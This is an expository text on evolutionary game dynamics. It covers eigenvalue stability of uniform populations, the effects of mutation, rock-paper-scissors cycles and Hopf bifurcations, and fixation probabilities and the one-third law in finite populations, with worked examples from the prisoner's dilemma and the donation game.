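The repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* is a good exercise. Two players play ten rounds. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.1. The strategies are to cooperate always, to defect always, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. The original model slightly reduces tit-for-tat's payoff to account for its memory; the table omits this reduction and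 uses $w=0.1$.

| Resident | Mutant | $a$ | $c$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always defect | always cooperate | 10 | 1 | −0.42 |
| always defect | tit-for-tat | 10 | 9.1 | −0.045 |
| tit-for-tat | always defect | 30 | 14 | −0.66 |
| tit-for-tat | always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| always cooperate | always defect | 30 | 50 | +0.76 |
| always cooperate | tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Always defecting passes both tests, though tit-for-tat comes close to invading because it loses to defectors only in the first round. Always cooperating fails. Tit-for-tat repels defectors easily but ties with unconditional cooperators, who can spread by drift and then allow defectors to invade.

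Linearisation also works with many strategies. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) analyses $n$ strategies together in a game of $n-1$ rounds. When everyone defects, the largest eigenvalue is $-P$, where $P$ is the payoff for a round of mutual defection, so no other strategy can invade.

The Jacobian is also diagonal when two populations play each other and each is uniform, with one eigenvalue for each possible mutant in either population. Song, Duong and Han (2026), in *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, drew the payoffs of such games at random, with two strategies in each population. Each of the four uniform states is stable with probability ¼, because both mutants have to fail and each does so half the time. A random game therefore has one stable uniform state on average, but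 a particular game may have none or more than one.

### When the eigenvalue is zero

If $a=c$, the payoff gap is $x(d-b)$, which itself vanishes as the mutants become rare. The linear term of $F$ is gone, and we have to go one order further:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}\approx\frac w2\,(d-b)\,x^2.$$

If $b>d$, write $\kappa=w(b-d)/2$. The solution is

$$x(t)=\frac{x(0)}{1+\kappa\,x(0)\,t}.$$

The mutants die out, but after a long time their share is roughly $1/(\kappa t)$, whatever it was at the start. With $w=0.1$ and $b-d=1$, a 1% minority takes 2,000 units of time to halve and another 4,000 to halve again, whereas each halving in the running example took 14 units. The residents in such a game therefore meet the definition of stability, but in practice they may carry mutants almost indefinitely.

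Recessive genes are an example of the slow case. A rare recessive allele is almost always paired with a normal copy, where it has no effect on fitness, so selection acts only on the few individuals with two copies. *Survival of a recessive allele in a Mendelian diploid model* (2015) finds a zero eigenvalue at the state without the allele, which makes linearisation inconclusive, so the paper uses centre manifold theory. Disturbances in the directions with negative eigenvalues fade fast, leaving motion along a curve (the centre manifold) that corresponds to the zero eigenvalue. The state is stable along this curve, which is enough to show that it is stable overall.

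With three or more strategies a tie can preserve a strategy for good. Suppose a strategy never does better than some rival and does worse only against a third strategy that is itself dying out. The penalty then fades before it has done its work. *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics* notes that under the ordinary replicator equation such weakly dominated strategies may persist at any positive share, whereas strictly dominated ones always disappear. (Random payoffs create zero growth rates of another kind, which need a test of their own.)

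### A negative eigenvalue and a large invasion

A few stag hunters die out among hare hunters, but a large enough group takes over. Every coordination game, in which each strategy does best against its own kind ($a>c$ and $d>b$), has such a threshold. It is an unstable rest point where the two payoffs are equal, and Traulsen and Hauert give its position, which in terms of the share of mutants is

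$$\hat x=\frac{a-c}{(a-c)+(d-b)}.$$

For tit-for-tat players among defectors, $a-c=0.9$ and $d-b=30-14=16$, so $\hat x=0.053$. The eigenvalue is −0.045, close to the −0.050 of the donation game, where a cooperator loses $s=1$ against residents. Yet cooperators in the donation game decline even from 99%, while in the repeated game 6% tit-for-tat players are enough to overturn universal defection. This difference can't be seen from $\lambda$, because raising $d$, the payoff mutants get from one another, can bring the threshold arbitrarily close to zero without changing $\lambda$.

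The strategy with the larger basin of attraction, the range of starting mixes that lead to it, is called risk dominant. A is risk dominant if $a+b>c+d$. Here the sums are 24 for defection and 39.1 for tit-for-tat, so defection, which resists invasion only weakly, also attracts few starting mixes. Weak resistance and a small basin need not go together. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, the sums are equal and the threshold is one half.

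### Mutation moves the rest point

With $\mu>0$, the limit equation includes the mutation term $\mu(1-2x)$, and $x=0$ is no longer a rest point. Strictly speaking it has no stability to test, but we can still expand $F$ around it:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}\approx\mu+\lambda x,\qquad \lambda=(1-\mu)\tanh\frac{w(c-a)}{2}-2\mu.$$

The $-2\mu$ is the slope of the mutation term. If $\lambda$ is negative, the right-hand side is zero at

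$$x^*\approx\frac{\mu}{|\lambda|},$$

where the supply of new mutants balances their removal. With $\mu=0.001$ the running example gives $\lambda\approx-0.0519$ and $x^*\approx0.0193$, so about 2% of the population cooperates at any time although selection is against it.

In the donation game we can check this exactly, because the payoff gap is $-s$ at every $x$ and $F$ is a quadratic. Let $k=(1-\mu)\tanh(ws/2)$, which is 0.0499 here. The rest points solve

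$$k x^2-(k+2\mu)\,x+\mu=0,$$

and the smaller root is 0.0196. The approximation is 2% too low. The slope of $F$ at this root, which is the true eigenvalue, is $-\sqrt{k^2+4\mu^2}=-0.0499$. So the rest point is stable, and a disturbance fades about as fast as it would without mutation.

*Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (2026) uses the same procedure in a model of people who help because somebody else has helped them. When the population contains only these helpers and defectors, and the mutation rate is small, the dynamics have a rest point near $x=0$, and the Jacobian at that point determines whether it is stable.

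Without mutation, changing the update rule changed the speed of selection but not whether the uniform population resisted invasion. With mutation, the rule also changes the position $\mu/|\lambda|$, which depends on the speed of selection relative to the mutation rate. Under the Moran process with mutation at birth, the slope at zero in the running example is $-0.113$, roughly twice the Fermi value, since the Fermi rule accepts only about half of the proposed changes. The cooperators' share therefore settles at about 0.9%, instead of 1.9% under the Fermi rule.

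There are three situations in which $\lambda$ and $x^*\approx\mu/|\lambda|$ mislead.

One case is heavy mutation. With cooperators as the residents and defectors as the mutants, $c-a=+1$. Raising $\mu$ to 0.03 makes the slope at zero negative, $0.048-0.06=-0.012$, but the formula then gives a rest point of 2.6, which is impossible for a share. The actual rest point has 68% defectors. The term $-2\mu$ pulls the population towards an even mix and does not help the residents resist invasion, so the sign of $c-a$ is still the one that matters.

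The formula also fails when a mutant ties with the residents. If $a=c$, then $\lambda=-2\mu$ and the formula gives one half whatever $b$ and $d$ are. If $b>d$, selection removes mutants at a rate proportional to $x^2$, and for small $\mu$ this balances mutation near $x=\sqrt{\mu/\kappa}$. For $w=0.1$, $b-d=1$ and $\mu=0.001$, this approximation gives 14%, and solving the full equation gives 13%. A strategy that ties with the residents is therefore nearly seven times as common as one whose payoff against them is 1 lower.

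The most treacherous case is a low threshold. Take defectors and tit-for-tat again, with $w=0.1$ and $\mu=0.001$. The slope at zero is $-0.047$ and the formula puts the rest point at 2.1%, well below the threshold of 5.3%. All seems fine. But $F$ is positive all the way from 0 to 5.3% and beyond, so there is no rest point there at all. As tit-for-tat players accumulate they start to meet each other, selection against them weakens, and the steady trickle of mutants carries them over the threshold. Keeping the next term of the expansion, $F\approx\mu+\lambda x+\kappa' x^2$, shows when this happens: a rest point near zero requires

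$$\lambda^2>4\mu\kappa'.$$

Here $\kappa'\approx0.89$, so the condition fails. Solving the full equation shows that universal defection, with its small residue of mutants, survives only if $\mu$ is below about 0.0006. It therefore does not survive a mutation rate of one in a thousand, even though defection is evolutionarily stable and has a negative eigenvalue.

### Which rest points survive a little mutation?

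Conversely, one can ask which equilibria of the mutation-free dynamics approximately persist when mutation is small. Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019) do this for several populations that play against one another in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*. They add the term $M(q_j-x_j)$ to each replicator equation, so individuals drop their type at rate $M$ and draw a new one from a fixed distribution $q$. The mutation term of the running example has this form, with $M=2\mu$ and $q$ an even split.

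A *mutation limit* is a state that the rest points of the mutating system approach as $M$ goes to zero, whatever $q$ is. It is *attracting* if those nearby rest points are stable for small enough $M$. The definition requires the same limit for every $q$ because otherwise one could make any Nash equilibrium look robust by choosing mutations that lead to it.

Most of the results follow from two observations. First, at a rest point with mutation, no strategy can earn more than $M$ above the average, so in the limit as $M$ vanishes nobody can gain by switching and the rest point is a Nash equilibrium. Second, the mutation term is linear, so the Jacobian with mutation is the old Jacobian minus $M$ times the identity matrix. Mutation therefore lowers every eigenvalue at a given point by exactly $M$, which is the $-2\mu$ term above.

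The first observation rules out rest points that exist only because nobody plays the other strategy and so nobody can copy it. In the donation game without mutation, universal cooperation is one of these. With $\mu=0.001$, the larger root of the quadratic is 1.02, just outside the possible range, so the rest point disappears. Universal defection is a strict Nash equilibrium whose eigenvalues are already negative without mutation, and mutation lowers them further. Bauer and colleagues prove that every strict Nash equilibrium is an attracting mutation limit. Their theorem applies to mutation rates below some bound, which is 0.0006 in the game between defection and tit-for-tat, so it is consistent with the collapse of defection in that game.

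Mutation can also stabilise an equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose at random. Under the replicator equation for two populations, the eigenvalues there are $\pm i/2$. The imaginary part of an eigenvalue gives the speed of rotation around the equilibrium, and the real part gives the rate at which the spiral widens or shrinks. Here the real part is zero, so the populations circle the equilibrium for ever. Any amount of mutation makes the real part negative, and the circles become inward spirals, though these can shrink very slowly. With $M=0.001$, a cycle lasts about 13 units of time and its amplitude takes about 690 units, or some 55 cycles, to halve. Bauer and colleagues point out that a biologist who watches a population for a short time might easily mistake such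 a spiral for a permanent cycle.

Small mutation does not stabilise a mixed state that selection pushes the population away from. In a two-population coordination game where matching pays 1 and mismatching 0, the mixed equilibrium has an eigenvalue of $+\tfrac12$, which stays positive under small mutation. In general, a state with any eigenvalue whose real part is positive cannot be an attracting mutation limit. If one population has two strategies with identical payoffs, the mutation limit is a line of equilibria rather than a single point, because the relative shares of those strategies in the limit depend entirely on $q$. In every game, once the mutation strength $M$ exceeds a certain value, there is only one rest point, which is stable and approaches $q$ as $M$ grows.

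### Rock-paper-scissors

A single population with two strategies can't cycle, since $x$ can only go up or down. With three strategies it can, and rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (Mobilia, 2009) assigns a payoff of 1 to the winner, $-\epsilon$ to the loser, and 0 for a draw. In a population of rock players under the replicator equation, a scissors mutant earns $-\epsilon$ and a paper mutant earns 1, so the eigenvalues are $-\epsilon$ and $+1$. Each uniform state resists one mutant but can be invaded by the other, so the state of interest is the mixed one, with a third of the population playing each strategy.

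If losers lose more than winners gain ($\epsilon>1$), the mixed state is unstable without mutation. Players of the same strategy draw and get 0, which is better than the negative average payoff in a mixed population, so when a strategy becomes a little more common, its players benefit from meeting each other more often. The population then swings ever closer to uniform rock, uniform paper and uniform scissors in turn, staying near each one for longer every time. In a finite population, one of these swings soon wipes out two strategies.

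Mobilia lets each player switch to either of the other strategies at rate $\mu$ each. The mixed state stays where it is, and its eigenvalues are

$$\frac{\epsilon-1}{6}-3\mu\;\pm\;i\,\frac{1+\epsilon}{2\sqrt3}.$$

Selection drives the spiral outward and mutation pulls it in. They balance at the critical rate

$$\mu_c=\frac{\epsilon-1}{18}.$$

The mixed state is stable when $\mu$ is above $\mu_c$. Below $\mu_c$, the population settles into a limit cycle, a regular oscillation of fixed size that grows as $\mu$ falls. This transition, in which a cycle appears as a pair of complex eigenvalues crosses from negative to positive real part, is called a Hopf bifurcation. For $\epsilon=1.225$ the critical rate is 0.0125. At $\mu=0.02$ the oscillations die away. At $\mu=0.01$ the shares oscillate steadily around one third with a period of about 10. At $\mu=0.001$ each strategy repeatedly comes close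 to extinction and then close to taking over. The distinction is less sharp in finite populations, because random fluctuations keep restarting the damped oscillation, so the population keeps cycling irregularly even where the mixed state is stable.

The threshold must be converted before it applies to another model. Under the Fermi rule with weak selection, and with $\mu$ as the total probability of mutating, it becomes $w(\epsilon-1)/18$. At $w=0.1$ and $\epsilon=1.225$ that is 0.00125, so at the running example's mutation rate of 0.001 the population would keep cycling. *Demographic noise slows down cycles of dominance* (2017) also finds a denominator of 18, with mutation at the same rate between every pair of strategies.

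Toupo and Strogatz (2015), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, asked how much of this depends on everyone mutating into everything. They allowed only some of the six possible switches. For patterns that leave the even mix in place, the critical rate is

$$\mu_c=\frac{\epsilon-1}{3\times(\text{number of allowed switches})},$$

in Mobilia's notation. All six switches give back the 18. Put differently, the rates of the allowed switches always have to add up to $(\epsilon-1)/3$. Even a single switch, say from rock to paper, needs approximately this rate when $\epsilon$ is close to 1, although the mixed state then moves away from equal thirds. Direction matters in other ways. If paper turns into rock, against the current of the game, a high enough rate lets rock and paper coexist with scissors extinct, which never happens when rock turns into paper.

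In all the patterns they examined, stable cycles exist arbitrarily close to zero mutation and a zero-sum game. They proved this for single switches and for patterns that keep the even mix, but left the general case open. They also note that mutation at birth would need a separate analysis.

The tournament rule of Veller and Rajpaul has the same structure. If one of three types beats both others, every starting mix converges to a state close to that type's uniform population, even with mutation. If none does, the mixed state is unstable without mutation, but every starting mix converges to it once the mutation rate exceeds a critical value, which is typically low.

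### Networks of strategies

In most of the literature on evolutionary games, "network" describes who meets whom. In *Hopf Bifurcations and Limit Cycles in Evolutionary Network Dynamics*, by Pais, Caicedo-Núñez and Leonard, the nodes are instead strategies, and an arrow from strategy $i$ to strategy $j$ gives the payoff that an $i$ player earns against a $j$ player. Individuals still meet at random, and the graph only represents the payoff matrix. In one application, the strategies are grammars, the payoff is the chance that a speaker of one grammar can parse a sentence from another, and mutation is a learner's mistake.

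Every strategy earns 1 against itself and less than 1 against any other. Each uniform state is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium and, without ongoing mutation, resists all rare mutants. To study how much mutation it takes to break this dominance and what follows, Pais and colleagues use the replicator-mutator equation with mutation at birth. They compare mutants that spread evenly over the other strategies with mutants that follow the arrows of the payoff network in proportion to the payoffs.

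Suppose three strategies form a ring. Each earns 0.2 against the next and 0 against the remaining one, and its mutants adopt the next strategy. For $\mu$ below 0.212 there are three stable rest points, each dominated by one strategy. At 0.212 all three disappear, each by merging with an unstable rest point, much as universal defection did in the tit-for-tat example. Between 0.212 and 0.3 the population cycles through the three strategies. At $\mu=0.3$ the real parts of the eigenvalues at the even mix change from positive to negative, so the even mix is stable above that value. If mutants are instead split evenly between the other two strategies, this change occurs at 0.286.

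If each strategy in the ring earns the same payoff against both neighbours, the eigenvalues are real and the population passes from dominance to the even mix without oscillating. With $N$ strategies that earn unequal payoffs from their two neighbours, the even mix has up to $(N-1)/2$ pairs of complex eigenvalues, rounded down. Each pair crosses the imaginary axis at its own mutation rate, though some of the calculated rates exceed 1 and so cannot occur. The resulting cycle is always stable for three strategies, but for four or more it may repel nearby states, in which case the crossing produces no lasting oscillation around the mix.

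In simulations with 20 strategies and random payoffs, often one strategy dominated at $\mu=0.01$, dominance oscillated at 0.15, and the population settled into a steady mix of strategies at 0.4. With other random payoffs, the population went from dominance to a mix as $\mu$ increased, without oscillating in between. When six strategies form two separate rings of three, there are two stable cycles, each dominated by the strategies of one ring, and the starting mix determines which one the population joins.

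## A finite population without mutation

The eigenvalue $\lambda$ describes the average course of a group of mutants large enough for chance effects to cancel out, but chance can decide the fate of the first mutant in a population of 100. In the running example, when a lone cooperator is among 99 defectors, the first change in the number of cooperators is a fall to zero with probability 0.525 and a rise to two with probability 0.475. The number can keep rising until no defector is left, although $\lambda$ is negative. A lone defector among cooperators has a positive $\lambda$, but the first change removes it with probability 0.475. We measure how much chance matters by the fixation probability, $\rho$.

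### The fixation probability

Let $\phi_i$ be the probability that $i$ mutants eventually take over, so that $\phi_0=0$, $\phi_N=1$ and $\rho=\phi_1$. The transition probabilities are those of the master equation. After one step there are $i-1$, $i$ or $i+1$ mutants, and the chance of a takeover now must equal the average of the chances after that step:

$$\phi_i=T^-_i\,\phi_{i-1}+(1-T^-_i-T^+_i)\,\phi_i+T^+_i\,\phi_{i+1}.$$

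Collecting terms gives a relation between neighbouring differences,

$$\phi_{i+1}-\phi_i=\frac{T^-_i}{T^+_i}\,(\phi_i-\phi_{i-1}).$$

The first difference is $\phi_1-\phi_0=\rho$. Each later one is the previous one times a ratio $T^-/T^+$, so the difference $\phi_{k+1}-\phi_k$ is $\rho$ times the product of the first $k$ ratios. All $N$ differences together add up to $\phi_N-\phi_0=1$. Hence

$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\prod_{i=1}^{k}\dfrac{T^-_i}{T^+_i}}.$$

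If the number of mutants is equally likely to rise or fall in every state, each product is 1 and $\rho=1/N$. This is the fixation probability of a neutral mutant and the benchmark for other mutants.

The fixation probability $\rho$ depends only on the ratio of $T^-$ to $T^+$, whereas the eigenvalue depends on their difference. Halving how often a rule copies therefore halves the eigenvalue but leaves $\rho$ unchanged. *Universality of weak selection* shows that the Moran and Fermi rules, whose slopes at zero differed by a factor of two in the running example, have the same fixation probability to first order in $w$.

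Under the Fermi rule the ratio is $e^{-w\Delta_i}$, where $\Delta_i$ is a mutant's payoff minus a resident's when there are $i$ mutants. If the gap is the same number $\Delta$ in every state, the sum is a geometric series and

$$\rho=\frac{1-e^{-w\Delta}}{1-e^{-wN\Delta}}.$$

Traulsen and Hauert point out that this is also the fixation probability of a mutant with a fixed relative fitness of $e^{w\Delta}$, an older result from population genetics.

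In the donation game the gap is constant. Suppose for simplicity that individuals also meet themselves, which makes it exactly $-1$ for a cooperator and $+1$ for a defector. With $w=0.1$ and $N=100$:

| Mutant | Residents | $\rho$ | Mutants needed per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperator | defectors | $4.8\times10^{-6}$ | 209,000 |
| neutral | any | 0.01 | 100 |
| defector | cooperators | 0.095 | 10.5 |

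A single defector fails to take over about nine times out of ten, even though defectors do better on average in every comparison. If the population of 100 starts with $i$ cooperators, they take over with probability $(e^{0.1i}-1)/(e^{10}-1)$, which reaches one half only at about $i=93$.

If individuals don't meet themselves, the gap is $-1-v/99$, and $v$ no longer cancels out. The lone cooperator can benefit every defector but not itself, so its chance falls to $3.6\times10^{-6}$ with a benefit of 3 and to $1.9\times10^{-6}$ with a benefit of 10.

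Published values of $w$ are not always directly comparable. In *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, Traulsen and colleagues sum an individual's payoffs over all its encounters instead of averaging them, which multiplies the effective selection intensity by $N-1$. They also give a closed formula, built from error functions, for games in which the gap varies with the number of mutants. For 20 players, the formula matched simulations with 10,000 runs per starting point.

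### Resisting invasion and resisting replacement

What should "stable" mean when any mutant might win? Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the ESS to finite populations. The essential correction, as Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, explains it, is that a lone mutant meets only residents, while each resident meets the mutant now and then. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, added a requirement about takeovers. Their definition has two parts:

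1. *Invasion resistance.* Selection opposes the first mutant, which earns less than the residents do:
$$c(N-1)<b+a(N-2).$$
2. *Replacement resistance.* Selection opposes a takeover, meaning that $\rho<1/N$. For weak selection this becomes
$$d(N-2)+c(2N-1)<b(N+1)+a(2N-4).$$

In a large population, invasion resistance reduces to $c<a$, the condition given by the sign of the eigenvalue, except when $a$ and $c$ tie. Neill gives the example $a=c=2$, $b=0$ and $d=-1$. The residents are evolutionarily stable by the classical definition, since $b>d$. But at every finite $N$, a lone mutant earns 2 and the residents earn slightly less, because each of them sometimes meets the mutant. Mutants do better than residents until there are three of them, so a few can persist however large the population is.

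In very small populations $a$ and $d$ hardly matter. With $N=2$ the only encounter is between one resident and one mutant, and both conditions become $c<b$. A strategy can then win by hurting its opponent more than itself, which biologists call spite. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) gives an example in which everyone earns 3 from meeting an A player and 1 from meeting a B player, whatever they play themselves. In an infinite population the two strategies are exactly neutral. In a finite one, an A player can't meet itself, so it has one fewer A player to meet than a B player does and earns less on average. When fitness equals payoff, a lone A has a fixation probability of $1/(2N)$ and a lone B has $3/(2N)$, at every $N$.

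The two parts of the definition rule out different mutants. Invasion resistance rules out mutants that have an advantage from the start, including those that never take over. In another of Taylor and colleagues' games ($a=1$, $b=2$, $c=1.1$, $d=1.9$), the rare type always does better, so mutants spread but tend to settle near an even mix. In populations of 11 to 29, selection favours the first mutant even though $\rho<1/N$. Replacement resistance rules out mutants that lose while rare but win once common, because a few may by chance get through the range of frequencies where they lose. The question for these mutants is how wide that range can be before they are too unlikely to cross it.

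### The one-third law

Suppose selection is so weak that $Nw$ times the payoff differences is much less than 1. Then each product in the formula for $\rho$ is close to 1, and

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}e^{-w\Delta_i}\approx 1-w\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_i,\qquad
\rho\approx\frac{1}{N-w\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_i}.$$

In the double sum, $\Delta_1$ appears for every $k$ from 1 to $N-1$, $\Delta_2$ for every $k$ from 2, and in general $\Delta_i$ appears $N-i$ times. So $\rho$ exceeds $1/N$ exactly when

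$$\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(N-i)\,\Delta_i>0.$$

This is a weighted average of the payoff gap in which states with few mutants count most. The weight on the state with $i$ mutants is proportional to $1-i/N$, the expected number of times that the line of a single neutral mutant grows from $i$ to $i+1$. Most lines die out early, so most of the copying happens while mutants are still rare.

The gap $\Delta_i$ is a straight line in $i$, and the average of a straight line is its value at the average point. With the weights $N-i$ the average of $i$ is $(N+1)/3$. Selection therefore favours replacement if mutants earn more than residents when there are $(N+1)/3$ of them. Written out in payoffs, with no self-meetings, this is Nowak and colleagues' inequality with its sign reversed. In a large population it becomes

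$$2c+d>2a+b.$$

If each strategy does best against its own kind, mutants earn more than residents when their share of the population is above the threshold $\hat x$ and less when it is below. The condition then becomes $\hat x<\tfrac13$, which is the one-third law. When it holds, selection can favour the replacement of a resident that is evolutionarily stable in the classical sense.

Nowak and colleagues derived the one-third law for the Moran process, and others have since found it in many other processes. According to *Universality of weak selection*, Lessard and Ladret proved it for a very broad class of population genetics models that includes the Wright-Fisher process. *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) states it as a theorem for starting frequencies that tend to zero. The mutants' chance of fixation is then higher than under neutrality if their fitness is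 above average at a frequency of one third.

The one-third law isn't universal. *Universality of weak selection* constructs an imitation rule that uses the cube of the payoff difference, $1/(1+e^{-\Delta^3})$ at full selection strength. Its linear term is zero, so the derivation above doesn't apply. Repeating the calculation with $\Delta_i^3$ in place of $\Delta_i$ gives a critical threshold of about 0.377 in a large population. *Fixation in large populations* (2014) limits the law differently, finding that one third is the critical frequency only where random fluctuations are very large compared with selection.

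The law is interesting because of tit-for-tat. Defectors are evolutionarily stable against tit-for-tat, so a standard argument held that reciprocators need to arrive in numbers or in clusters. In the ten-round game from the previous section, the threshold is 0.053. With $w=0.1$ and $N=100$, a single tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.056, more than five times the neutral value. For nearly the same payoffs and weak selection, Nowak and colleagues calculate that selection favours this takeover only if the repeated game lasts, on average, more than 10.5 rounds in a population of three, 6.75 in a population of four, and 3 in a large population.

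### Two games with the same eigenvalue

Let $(a,b,c,d)=(1,1,0,5)$. Residents earn 1 whomever they meet. A mutant earns nothing from a resident and 5 from another mutant. Since $c-a=-1$, the eigenvalue at $w=0.1$ is $-0.04996$, the same as for cooperators in the donation game. By the linear test, residents in the two games are equally resistant to invasion.

At $N=100$ the residents also pass the finite-population test for invasion, since $0<1+98$. They fail the test for replacement because the left-hand side is $5\times98=490$ and the right-hand side is $101+196=297$. The threshold is $\hat x=1/(1+4)=0.2$, well below one third.

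The condition with 490 and 297 assumes weak selection, but with $N=100$ and $w=0.1$ the product $Nw$ is 10, which isn't small, so the result needs to be checked with the exact formula. For a lone B player among A players, the formula gives a takeover probability of $\rho=0.0118$ with self-meetings and 0.0108 without them. Both are slightly above the neutral value $1/N=0.01$, so selection favors the mutant, though most mutants still vanish. A lone A player among B players takes over with probability only $4\times10^{-9}$.

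The table compares the two games as the population grows, with $w=0.1$ and self-meetings throughout.

| $N$ | Neutral, $1/N$ | $\rho$ with payoffs (1, 1, 0, 5) | $\rho$, cooperator in the donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.030 | $7\times10^{-4}$ |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0118 | $4.8\times10^{-6}$ |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.0029 | $2\times10^{-10}$ |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | $4.3\times10^{-7}$ | $4\times10^{-45}$ |

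The eigenvalue is the same in every row and both columns. It measures selection against the first few mutants, while $\rho$ depends on selection at every mutant frequency up to 100%. In the donation game, selection opposes the mutants at every frequency. With payoffs (1, 1, 0, 5), selection against them weakens steadily as their frequency rises, reaches zero at 20%, and favours them above that.

Selection favours replacement only up to about 125 players. Taylor and colleagues found a similar range in a game with a threshold of 2/9, where fitness equals payoff. In that game, selection opposes the first mutant at every population size but favours replacement for $N$ from 10 to 76. Nowak and colleagues explain that tit-for-tat has an optimal population size because helping a competitor is too great a disadvantage in a very small group, while selection acts too reliably against a few tit-for-tat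 players in a very large one.

Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, show that no population size is large enough for the eigenvalue alone to be a sufficient test in every game. They study groups whose members contribute to a public good, where each member receives a benefit that depends on the total contribution and bears a cost that depends on its own. Mutants contribute very slightly more or less than residents. For every $N$, they find benefit and cost functions for which selection opposes the invasion of all sufficiently similar mutants yet favours their fixation. This is possible because a mutant that differs very little from residents has a payoff close to theirs, so chance remains strong relative to selection even in an enormous population. For some games, which strategy fixes also depends on the update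 process, however large $N$ is. They also give a condition on the benefit and cost functions under which resistance to invasion implies resistance to replacement once the population is large enough, whatever the update process.

### When replacement is too rare to matter

For a fixed game and a fixed $w$, a resident that does strictly better against itself than mutants do is safe in the limit. Nowak and colleagues prove that $\rho$ goes to zero as $N$ grows. How fast it does so depends on the area between zero and the payoff gap over the range where mutants lose. With a threshold at $\hat x$ that area is a triangle, and once selection dominates chance

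$$\rho\ \text{ shrinks roughly like }\ e^{-wN(a-c)\hat x/2}.$$

With payoffs (1, 1, 0, 5) the exponent is $-wN/10$. It is about $-1.3$ at $N=126$, where the mutants' advantage over neutrality disappears, and $-10$ at $N=1{,}000$. At the larger size, one takeover takes 2.3 million mutants on average, or about 6,400 years at one mutant a day. In the donation game mutants are at a disadvantage at every frequency, so the area is a full rectangle instead of a triangle, and the exponent is $-wN$.

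Raising $w$ eventually has the same effect as raising $N$, but not at first. At $N=100$, the mutants with payoffs (1, 1, 0, 5) have $\rho=0.0103$ at $w=0.001$, 0.0128 at $w=0.01$ and a maximum of 0.015 near $w=0.04$. Above $w\approx0.13$ selection opposes replacement, and at $w=1$, $\rho$ is $7\times10^{-6}$. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) reports that $\rho$ has at most one maximum or minimum at intermediate selection intensities. Under strong selection the finite-population criterion becomes the infinite-population one. The one-third law therefore applies only when selection is very weak, and a resident that fails it may be secure at realistic selection intensities.

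How large $N$ must be to count as "large" depends on $d$. If $d$ is enormous, a single mutant only has to produce a second by chance, after which the mutants nearly always take over. Under the Fermi rule at $w=0.1$, with $a=b$, $a-c=1$ and no self-meetings, $\rho$ approaches 0.475 as $d$ grows, at any $N$.

Cooperators rarely take over in the running example, but when one does, the takeover lasts about 109 units of time on average, by Traulsen and Hauert's formula. A defector takes the same time to replace cooperators, and a neutral mutant takes 198. Nearly all the wait for a takeover is spent waiting for a mutant that succeeds. Counting attempts in this way assumes that mutants arrive one at a time, and *Mutation—selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (Antal, Traulsen and colleagues, 2008) limits the use of fixation probabilities to mutation rates low enough for this to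 hold. *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Dubey and Chakraborty, 2026) extends both resistance conditions to networks and to two mutant types at once.

In games where the rare type always does better, by contrast, the takeover itself is slow. Traulsen and colleagues simulated the snowdrift game, where cooperating is the best reply to a defector and defecting is the best reply to a cooperator. With 20 players, the chance that cooperators take over was almost the same whether they started at 25% or 75% of the population. It was about 15% at one selection intensity and about 2% at twice that intensity. The starting share matters so little because the population spends a long time near the mixed state. The time until either strategy fixes grows exponentially with both $N$ and $w$, so a large population in practice stays mixed, even though one strategy must eventually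 disappear.

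## Adding small mutation so that the process cannot get stuck

So far, every finite population has ended up uniform and stayed that way. With any mutation rate above zero, it no longer stays uniform. In a population of all cooperators or all defectors, the other type now appears with probability $\mu$ per step. From a mixed state the count can go up or down by one, so the population can reach any state from any other. The master equation then has exactly one *stationary distribution*, a set of probabilities $\psi_0,\dots,\psi_N$ that a further step leaves unchanged. The probabilities converge to it from every starting state, and in the long run $\psi_i$ is the share of time the population spends with $i$ mutants.

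With mutation, the population eventually leaves every state, so "stable" needs a new definition. A homogeneous state is usually called stable if the population spends most of its time there.

With two strategies the stationary distribution is easy to calculate. The count moves by at most one per step, so in the long run it must go from $i-1$ to $i$ as often as from $i$ back to $i-1$:

$$\psi_{i-1}\,T^+_{i-1}=\psi_i\,T^-_i.$$

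This condition is known as detailed balance. To solve it, we set $\psi_0$ to 1, compute each later value from the one before, and divide all the values by their sum. *How small are small mutation rates?* (Wu, Gokhale and colleagues, 2011) gives the result for the Fermi rule with mutation used in the worked example.

### The critical mutation rate

Suppose first that all payoffs are equal. Chance then pushes the population towards the two uniform states and mutation pushes it back towards an even mix. Putting the Fermi probabilities with $w=0$ into detailed balance gives

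$$\frac{\psi_i}{\psi_{i-1}}=\frac{(N-i+1)(i-1+\alpha)}{i\,(N-i+\alpha)},\qquad \alpha=\frac{2N\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

If $\alpha=1$, the numerator equals the denominator for every $i$, and the population spends the same time in each of its $N+1$ states. That happens at

$$\mu=\frac{1}{2N+1},$$

which is the critical mutation rate, about 0.005 for $N=100$. Below it the distribution is U-shaped, with peaks at the two uniform states. Above it there is a single hump in the middle.

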